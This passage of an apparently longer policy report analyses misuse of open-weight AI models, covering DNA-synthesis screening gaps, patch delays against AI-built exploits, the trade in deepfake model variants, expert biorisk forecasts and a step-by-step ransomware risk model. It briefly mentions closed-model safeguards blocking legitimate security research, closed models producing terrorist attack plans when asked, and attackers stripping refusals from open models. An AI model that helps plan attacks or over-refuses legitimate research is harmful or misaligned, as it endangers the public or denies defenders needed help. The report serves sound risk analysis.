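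The group scored each tool from −1 to 1, where 1 means every result was correct and 0 is no better than guessing. On the shortest pieces that tools were expected to handle by October 2026 under US guidance, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. A supplier's protection therefore depends a good deal on which tool it buys.

These results are encouraging, but staff from the four toolmakers helped write both papers, and the tests relied on computer predictions of which redesigned proteins would still work. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins found, somewhat reassuringly, that current design programs may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition while keeping its function. Wittmann and colleagues expect the programs to improve, and say suppliers will need software that can predict what a sequence does. No such software is ready for use.

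False alarms matter too, because a person has to review them. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of which are dangerous, and its software flags 97 percent of dangerous orders and 2 percent of harmless ones. Staff would review about 2,000 harmless orders to find nine or ten dangerous ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would halve their work and barely change the number of attacks stopped.

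### Which suppliers screen

Good screening software only helps if suppliers use it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the world's more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. By an older, more reassuring estimate, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, carry out about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis.

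Both figures can be right, because the largest companies are the most likely to screen. The share of suppliers that screen matters more to an attacker than the share of sales screened, since one careless supplier may be enough.

Audits have found that suppliers stop far less than software can detect. In one audit, 36 of 38 suppliers sent undercover buyers DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. The audit predates the recent software updates, so suppliers may do better now. But it is closer to what an attacker would face than the NIST test, which only measured how well software sorts sequences. The audit also tested whether suppliers use such software and act on its warnings.

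Cost is one reason that suppliers don't screen. The research on customer verification cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for legitimacy screening of gene-length orders. That is cheap for society, but a supplier that skips the check can charge less or deliver sooner. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis in which each £1 spent on screening produces about £3.50 in security benefits. The supplier pays for the screening, but nearly all of the benefit goes to the public. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which is a matter for expert judgement.

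This explains why many suppliers want regulation. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that makers of synthetic DNA are asking Congress for enforceable rules. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. The AI companies also have an interest in this, because with tighter control of DNA, preventing misuse depends less on their models.

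### Partial coverage and what happens after a refusal

IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of suppliers would have to screen orders to meaningfully reduce the risk. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants to pass that level by 2030 and wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add the condition that attackers should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through.

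For example, suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, and 90 percent of those would catch a particular order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72 percent chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them with no chance of being caught.

The outcome also depends on what a supplier does after detecting a suspicious order. If it only refuses the order, the attacker can try elsewhere and has an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five random attempts. If the supplier reports the order and the police respond immediately, the attacker's chance stays at 28 percent because they can't try again after a failed attempt. Reporting suspicious orders could therefore add more protection than further improving software that already detects 97 percent of redesigned sequences.

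Monrad and colleagues want better ways of passing signs of misuse to the police, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other parts of the supply chain, including automated laboratories, contract research companies and live pathogens. Although their organisation has championed screening, they acknowledge that advances in biology and AI agents have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated, and that screening may eventually prove less robust than they had hoped.

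### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy, the first in the United States to include verification and penalties. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

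The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a company. New machines must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The biggest gap is that the policy does not apply to buyers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens falls outside federal funding. That figure understates the problem, since someone planning an attack need not be a researcher. The policy would protect against such a person mainly if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers also screen all other orders, which it encourages but does not require.

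*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out the many synthesisers already in use, since it encourages manufacturers to buy back these machines but doesn't require it. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a natural pandemic too. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

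Congress could close the largest gap by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to impose this requirement, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and in November NTI was urging sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

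Rules elsewhere vary widely. The UK's October 2024 guidance is broader than the American policy in that it addresses all users and providers, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, but it is only guidance. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled pathogens and toxins without telling suppliers how to screen for it. Singapore controls exports of synthetic DNA, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* uses both countries to illustrate how few have fully updated their laws. Zakaria and colleagues note that an international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024 but does not bind any government.

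American rules could still have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This is plausible for suppliers that sell to American universities, but those with only local customers have no such incentive.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

In computer security, the closest equivalent to a DNA supplier's check is a patch, a software fix that removes a flaw attackers could use. AI can help find flaws and write patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have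 improved greatly since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and AI has done less to speed up installation. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the equipment that lets staff connect from home. Over the year, owners fully repaired only about 54 percent of these flaws, and the median repair took 32 days. Owners often have good reasons to wait, since an update can break other software or require a hospital or factory to shut down equipment.

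Attackers have used this delay to study a patch and learn which flaw it repairs. Google's Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Open-weight models can shorten this time further, as GLM-5.3 did when it turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

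If an owner installs a patch after 32 days and attackers need five days to build an attack from it, the computer is exposed for 27 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 31 days. Restricting the model so that attackers need five days again would cut exposure by only four days. Halving the time to install the patch would cut it by 16 days, whichever model attackers used.

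Finding more flaws helps defenders only to the extent that they keep up with installing the patches, and it can also make matters worse for owners who install them slowly. If AI doubles the number of patches that software makers publish, an owner who takes 32 days to install each one has twice as many periods of exposure.

Whether open models help attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the defender. The maker of a web browser can run a model on its own code before release, fix the flaws it finds and update every user automatically. Attackers can run the same model, but they start later, and the flaws they find may already be fixed. Open weights are particularly useful for this work because a company does not have to show unreleased code to an AI developer, and the safeguards on closed models can block legitimate security research, as they did during Hugging Face's investigation.

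A small clinic with old equipment is in the opposite position. It has nobody to run the model, and its supplier may have stopped publishing patches. Attackers can break in using known methods, so a cheap open model that can try those methods against thousands of such targets helps them a great deal. Nearly all the attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses of this kind.

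The burden of patching is also uneven. Software makers write the patches, while their customers have to install them and deal with any interruption. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies use, and hundreds of reports from a model may create more work for them than they save unless they come with good fixes. Automatic updates shift much of the burden back to the software maker, which can test a patch once for all its customers.

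### The trade in deepfake models

A deepfake is a realistic fabricated image of a real person. People who want to make sexual deepfakes of a particular woman often use a variant of an open-weight image generator that someone has fine-tuned to depict her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, University of Oxford, 2025) measured how easy these variants are to get by analysing the descriptions of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

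Researchers found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that depicted identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent depicted women, who ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions indicated that the variant was for sexual images, although both sites' terms prohibited this.

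The counts do not measure harm directly. Someone may download a variant several times and never use it, or download it once and make thousands of images. Some variants were probably for parody or fan art. The study also could not count variants that people kept private, which may well include many of those depicting classmates or colleagues.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models and images that depict real people, but only after outside pressure. It cited payment companies and new laws, and its card processor cut it off the same month. It had prohibited sexual images of real people for years, but that rule required moderators to judge what a model was for. Banning all depictions of real people is easier to enforce, but it also excludes harmless uses.

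In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had responded by re-uploading more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about one in seven, if the Oxford count is a fair measure of how many existed before. People who had already downloaded the others could keep them or share them privately. But someone without technical skill now had to look harder, and Kapoor and colleagues had identified easy access to ready-made variants as the main way open models add to this harm.

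Withdrawing a service can also force a site to close. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. Its users lost a collection of videos and a place to exchange advice and commission images. Such a place would take longer to rebuild elsewhere than a set of files.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law gives victims a remedy they previously lacked in much of the country, but it applies after publication and does not ban the models that generate the images. Victims also have to find the images first, and they may never learn of those shared in private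 groups.

### Comparing the three harms

The table compares who could block each kind of misuse outside the model and how easily an attacker could get around them.

| | Biological weapons | Computer intrusion | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | More than 700 known DNA suppliers; a few dominate complex orders | One maker for each product, but every owner must install the patch | Two main model-sharing sites in the Oxford study; a few card networks |
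| Who pays | Mostly suppliers | Software makers and owners | Hosting sites, platforms, and victims who search for images |
| Ease of substitution | Hard for complex DNA, unless the attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen | Easy: another flaw, a stolen password or another target | Easy for existing files; harder for a paid service |
| Coverage across borders | Patchy; few countries have binding rules | A patch works in any country once installed | Card networks operate worldwide; criminal law is national |

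Having few suppliers helps defenders only if attackers can't easily replace what they supply. Model-sharing sites have the same weakness as the spammers' main registrar, since a user can upload the same file to another site in minutes. DNA suppliers are far more numerous, but an attacker can't copy physical DNA as they would a file. Screening by DNA suppliers therefore has more potential than action against hosting sites, if enough suppliers do it.

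The clearest advantage of payment firms is their reach across borders. The banks that served spammers were in countries including Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis. Brand owners did not need new laws in any of these countries, because every bank had a contract with Visa or Mastercard and could not easily do without it. DNA suppliers do not share a comparable dependence, so governments would have to create one, for example by buying only from suppliers that screen, as the United States now requires of its grantees.

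Substitution also depends on what the attacker wants. A thief may settle for any vulnerable company, but someone who wants images of a particular classmate won't switch to a stranger, and may give up if the tools are no longer easy to find. A terrorist group that wants a particular pathogen has few substitutes for the pathogen's DNA, but may be willing to spend years looking for a supplier.

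## Expert forecasts and numerical risk models

Nobody can run an experiment to measure how often terrorists would cause an epidemic with a model's help, so analysts who want to estimate risks like this have to rely on expert judgement. Some ask experts for the final probability directly, while others ask about many small parts of an attack and calculate the probability from the answers. Either method could help compare intervention points that are hard to test against each other, such as keeping weights closed and screening DNA orders.

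### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI and protective measures.

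| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed weights, better safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers about AI capabilities were similar. An increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and possibly many more, because only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people count. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates to assess the risk of epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It concludes that AI help with both making a pathogen and planning an attack might raise the annual probability from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.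 That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore needs to estimate severity as well as probability.

The capability the experts were asked about may also explain only part of the increase in their estimates. Most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When told to assume that it would happen by early 2026, they might reasonably have concluded that AI was progressing faster in general, and raised their estimates for 2028 partly for that reason.

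### One estimate for several safeguards

The 0.4 percent estimate applies if governments require frontier models to have closed weights, developers add safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering harmful requests), and major economies make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability added.

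The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, treats closed weights and jailbreaking safeguards as a single measure and gives the result of combining it with screening. The result is encouraging for the combination, but it doesn't show how much each measure contributes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only screening is left. If the two measures reduce the risk by the same proportion, screening alone would lower it to about 0.7 percent. If screening accounts for nearly all of the reduction, publishing the weights adds little risk, and if it accounts for almost none, the risk stays close to 1.25 percent.

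The comparison with the original 0.3 percent is also slightly misleading, because mandatory screening would stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower that figure too. AI could still add a good deal of risk even with all the measures in place.

### How far apart the forecasters were

Median forecasts conceal very large disagreements on this subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the same institute of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The survey covered a slightly broader event, a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter at or above 1 percent.

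The higher of those two figures is 200 times the lower. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. It would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at the lower estimate and 500 at the higher one. Two governments using different estimates could agree fully on how the measure works and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

This survey also asked forecasters to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, which provided a rare check on their accuracy. The median prediction was that 27 percent of novices with models, or about 21 of the 77 people in that group, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. Virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for superforecasters. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but all three overestimated how much the models would help.

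The experts in the earlier study underestimated how soon models would pass a difficult written test. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on one by April 2025, years before most of the experts expected it. Forecasters also overestimated how much such models would help a novice in a laboratory. These errors partly cancel in a forecast of epidemics, though nobody knows by how much.

The later survey took place after o3 had met the condition, and its median was still 0.3 percent, so 1.5 percent is not the experts' current estimate. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning what the trial had found, their median fell to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a future trial found 25 percent of novices succeeding with models and 5 percent without. In their view, a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only about double the risk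 of an outbreak, presumably because an attacker has to overcome many other obstacles.

The forecasters' answers were much closer together in the second round than in the first. By then they had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial result, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

SaferAI has tried to make such estimates easier to inspect by breaking them into parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model uses the earlier formula for expected harm, with attempts split into two factors:

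Yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as gaining access or stealing data. They generally include a step only if the whole attack would fail without it. They first estimate every factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help, using incident reports, surveys and case studies.

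The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor, for which Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. An expert sees a benchmark task and estimates, for example, how often attackers would get into a company's network if their AI could solve that task and all the easier ones. The estimated effect on real attacks therefore depends on the expert's judgment as well as the benchmark score.

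Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine models. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning and answered again. The process required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight models Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists. For comparison, they also ran the simulated specialists on the model the experts had assessed.

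A Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty through to the final result. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible totals. An expert who is pessimistic about several factors produces some very high totals, which would be rarer if each run mixed different experts' answers.

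### A ransomware attack on a small company

The human experts worked on the model of criminal groups of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group gets in through a known flaw in a system connected to the internet, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals or groups that use rented ransomware and narrow these to ten groups by size, target and method. They assume that each group makes 200 attempts a year and that only 30 percent of victims pay the ransom. A successful attempt costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery because most victims don't pay.

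The table shows the most likely probability of success at each step, given success at the step before. The figures with AI come from the simulated specialists and assume the best benchmark scores as of October 2025. Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates where attackers already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, so those steps have the same figures with and without AI.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
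|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Map the network | 85% | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 85% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 82% |
| **All steps** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** |

Without AI, 10 groups make 200 attempts each per year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $0.8 million in damage, for a yearly harm of about $102 million. With AI, the most likely values are 12 groups, 215 attempts each and $0.91 million in damage per success. Small improvements at five steps also raise the overall success rate by more than half, which brings the yearly harm to about $245 million.

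Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate, because some of the estimates are very lopsided. In the full simulation, the middle 90 percent of results for harm with AI range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Even this range may be too low, because the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

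### Using the model to compare defences

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. They include no term for safeguards in their risk models, but they suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

In the ransomware example, keeping AI away from every group would reduce the harm by $143 million, from $245 million to $102 million. If half the groups could still use an altered open model, the reduction would be about $71 million. Halving the attackers' chance of getting in, perhaps by installing patches faster, would reduce the harm by about $122 million even if every group had AI. For this kind of attack, better patching could therefore prevent nearly as much harm as perfect control over models, which is unattainable once capable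 weights are public.

But the patching figure assumes that blocked groups don't switch to another way in. This scenario covers only groups that exploit software flaws, and ransomware attacks on companies of this size start about as often with stolen passwords. The model also leaves out the cost of each defence, so it can't show by itself which one to buy.

None of the four main factors consistently explains most of the increase in harm across the nine models. AI tends to help most with getting into systems, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The number of attempts per group is never the biggest factor, partly because the simulated specialists expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to hold attackers back.

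The attacks of autumn 2026 cast doubt on that last result, because AI seems mainly to have increased the number of attempts. The ransomware groups in the model make about four attempts a week, whereas one server running ARTEX targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. However, that server belonged to a spy group, and sources define an attempt differently.

In two of the models, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI also reduces the expected harm. The simulated specialists predicted that current AI might mislead or slow down such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by removing some very high values. Because this second effect comes from the method, the results are poor evidence that spies do better without AI.

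### Objections and replies

Averaging many experts' answers cancels out individual mistakes but not errors they all share, as the virologists' predictions for the laboratory trial show. Five characters played by one language model are even more likely to share errors, and their answers varied less than the human experts' answers.

There are also few people with the right knowledge. SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, also co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study and is among the advisers thanked in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Jair Aguirre led RAND's hacking trial and co-authored the SaferAI models. Their experience is valuable, but because these projects share people, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

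Murray and colleagues reply that nuclear safety also relies on expert judgement, and that there is often no alternative, since nobody can run a realistic trial with a foreign intelligence service or test an AI model that does not exist yet. They also argue that publishing exact numbers lets critics identify the estimate they disagree with. These are good reasons to publish the risk models, but weaker reasons to act on them. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and think the results are more useful for comparing risks.

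Critics of such models also object that multiplying the probabilities of the steps treats the steps as independent. This objection only partly applies to SaferAI's work, because its experts estimate each step assuming that the attacker has passed the previous one. Their estimates account for the dependence between steps if they picture the more skilled attackers who get that far, but not for links between the other factors. For example, if AI attracts many new groups, they may be less skilled than the existing ones, so the number of groups would rise while the average success rate fell.

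The link between benchmarks and real attacks is probably the weakest part of the method. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the phishing model shows the largest increase in risk at the October 2025 level. For ransom negotiations, Murray and colleagues used Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, but they admitted that neither benchmark was ideal. They want better benchmarks for these skills, and they could substitute new ones without rebuilding each model from scratch.

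### Harms nobody has imagined

A risk model can only include attacks that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central limitation of current analysis. They describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past experience. SaferAI's method is open to this criticism, since it deliberately favours kinds of attack that have been common before. Its formula also fails for an attack that nobody has yet attempted, because if the number of groups attempting it without AI is zero, any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

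Leaving a kind of harm out of a risk model can matter more than any error in the model's estimates. Suppose a risk model covers every familiar kind of attack, and the total expected harm comes to $100 million a year. If it omits a disaster that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm, the expected harm is actually $300 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and costly each would be. The two groups would repeat this regularly so that more harms are imagined before they occur. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind direction.

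Writing out a full story can also lower an estimate, because a vaguely feared outcome may turn out to require several unlikely events. But the underwriters would have no past losses to work from, so their probabilities would still be judgements and would share many of the weaknesses of the forecasts above. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack need a different method from theirs.

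### Predictions that events could test

Estimates of a small yearly risk are hard to prove wrong. A year without an epidemic is almost certain whether the chance of one is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. Once an attack has occurred, a prediction about how it would happen is easier to check than these estimates.

Stephen Casper and three co-authors made nine such predictions in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed model with poor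 safeguards.

To confirm the prediction, investigators would have to show that an attack of that size depended on AI, and identify the model. That may be hard if the attacker ran an open model privately. An attack that used a well-protected closed model would refute the prediction, but only if people agree beforehand on what counts as well protected. Otherwise, almost any closed model that helps with such an attack will seem poorly protected in hindsight.

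The definition matters because if a closed model contributed to a mass-casualty attack, its developer would probably dispute the label "poorly safeguarded". According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that four closed models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The article also says that 27 former Boko Haram members were interviewed and said the group had used major frontier systems to improve its weapons and tactics. These uses go well beyond propaganda, although none has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

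The prediction also doesn't distinguish open models from weakly protected closed ones. If it came true, it would support the conclusion that publishing weights was the decisive mistake only if the attacker had relied on something open weights made possible, such as removing the model's refusals or avoiding an account ban.

Casper made a more precise forecast about hacking in the same interview. He said an open model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models tend to be about six months behind. AISI and CAISI could check this by testing a new open model on the same simulated network attack and browser flaws they used for Kimi K3, and comparing its scores with those of the two closed models. A match on the developer's own benchmark would be weaker evidence.

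## How developers and governments have chosen where to act

Developers and governments have had to decide what to do about open-weight models while experts disagreed widely about the risk. Most have allowed publication and focused on testing models, delaying releases or strengthening defences. Concern about misuse only partly explains these choices, because open models are also commercially valuable and the United States is competing with China.

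### The American decision to monitor

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, how to handle models with published weights. In its report the following July, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches* compares this approach with restricting weights and with accepting or promoting openness.

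NTIA based its decision on marginal risk. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence of such risk to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule out restricting future models. It worried that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the missing evidence.

If a government waits for evidence before restricting open models, that evidence might be a disaster caused by a model nobody can withdraw. To address this risk, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) proposed monitoring closed models, which usually gain a capability first. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before any open model has the capability. It therefore recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where the law allows.

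Under NTIA's proposal, officials would choose warning signs for each risk, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. Once a sign crossed its threshold, they could restrict weights, control physical materials or improve email filters. NTIA expected that the most effective measures would often be downstream of the weights.

The agency decided against licensing, mandatory staged release and bans on hosting certain models. It thought such rules could slow safety research, drive investment abroad and face constitutional challenges on free speech grounds. It also noted that a rule for large models would miss the image generators people use to make sexual deepfakes, because those generators have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

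Biden's order is now defunct, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* records, but part of the advice is still followed. CAISI tests leading open models, and the British and American governments can both estimate how far these trail closed ones. The lag has shrunk to about three months in general and perhaps six for hacking. NTIA's plan requires officials to notice a capability, assess it and adopt a rule within that time. In June 2026, President Trump gave officials 60 days just to design a voluntary review.

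### A two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected late in training. The model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit real flaws. Its predecessor scored 24.4 percent, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 percent.

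Z.ai intervened at the diffusion step. Axios reports that selected security partners received access in controlled environments during the delay. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that paying customers could also use the model through Z.ai's own service from the first day. Neither report explains what the partners could do that ordinary customers could not.

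Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports. The licence requires a security review only for businesses that host the model for others and have annual revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai decides what the review involves, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, but an attacker would probably prefer a small host or a private computer, neither of which needs a review.

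Z.ai could have restricted GLM-5.3 in a more lasting way by keeping it closed. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Z.ai's business depends partly on being open, and the company argued that defenders need an "open shield".

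Two weeks was enough time to test the model but not to repair the software it could attack. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai's systems had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of them by the launch. Some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but owners often take weeks to install an available fix. Many of these flaws were therefore probably still open when the weights came out, and someone else running GLM-5.3 might find them.

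The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had tied it to progress on repairs, for instance by waiting until maintainers of the most widely used projects had published fixes. Z.ai could also have published the results of its extra safety tests. The model card lists capability scores but omits them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-week delay changed anything. By contrast, OpenAI published the results of its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous.

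Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code in the joint British and American test. That is weak reassurance, because GLM-5.3 scored far higher on the same set of flaws. The NCSC saw attacks by AI agents rise from September but did not link them to GLM-5.3, and the best-documented campaign used DeepSeek.

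Z.ai's model card shows 410,074 downloads in one month. Later evidence that the release was a mistake could affect only the next model.

### The June order and its emphasis on defence

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that intervenes at several points. The National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The government then helps choose those partners, who can use the time to protect critical infrastructure.

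A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and that it avoids heavy regulation to protect American innovation.

The test for a covered model concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify on that ground, although NTIA had listed biological weapons among the main risks to watch.

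Much of the order is about adaptation. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

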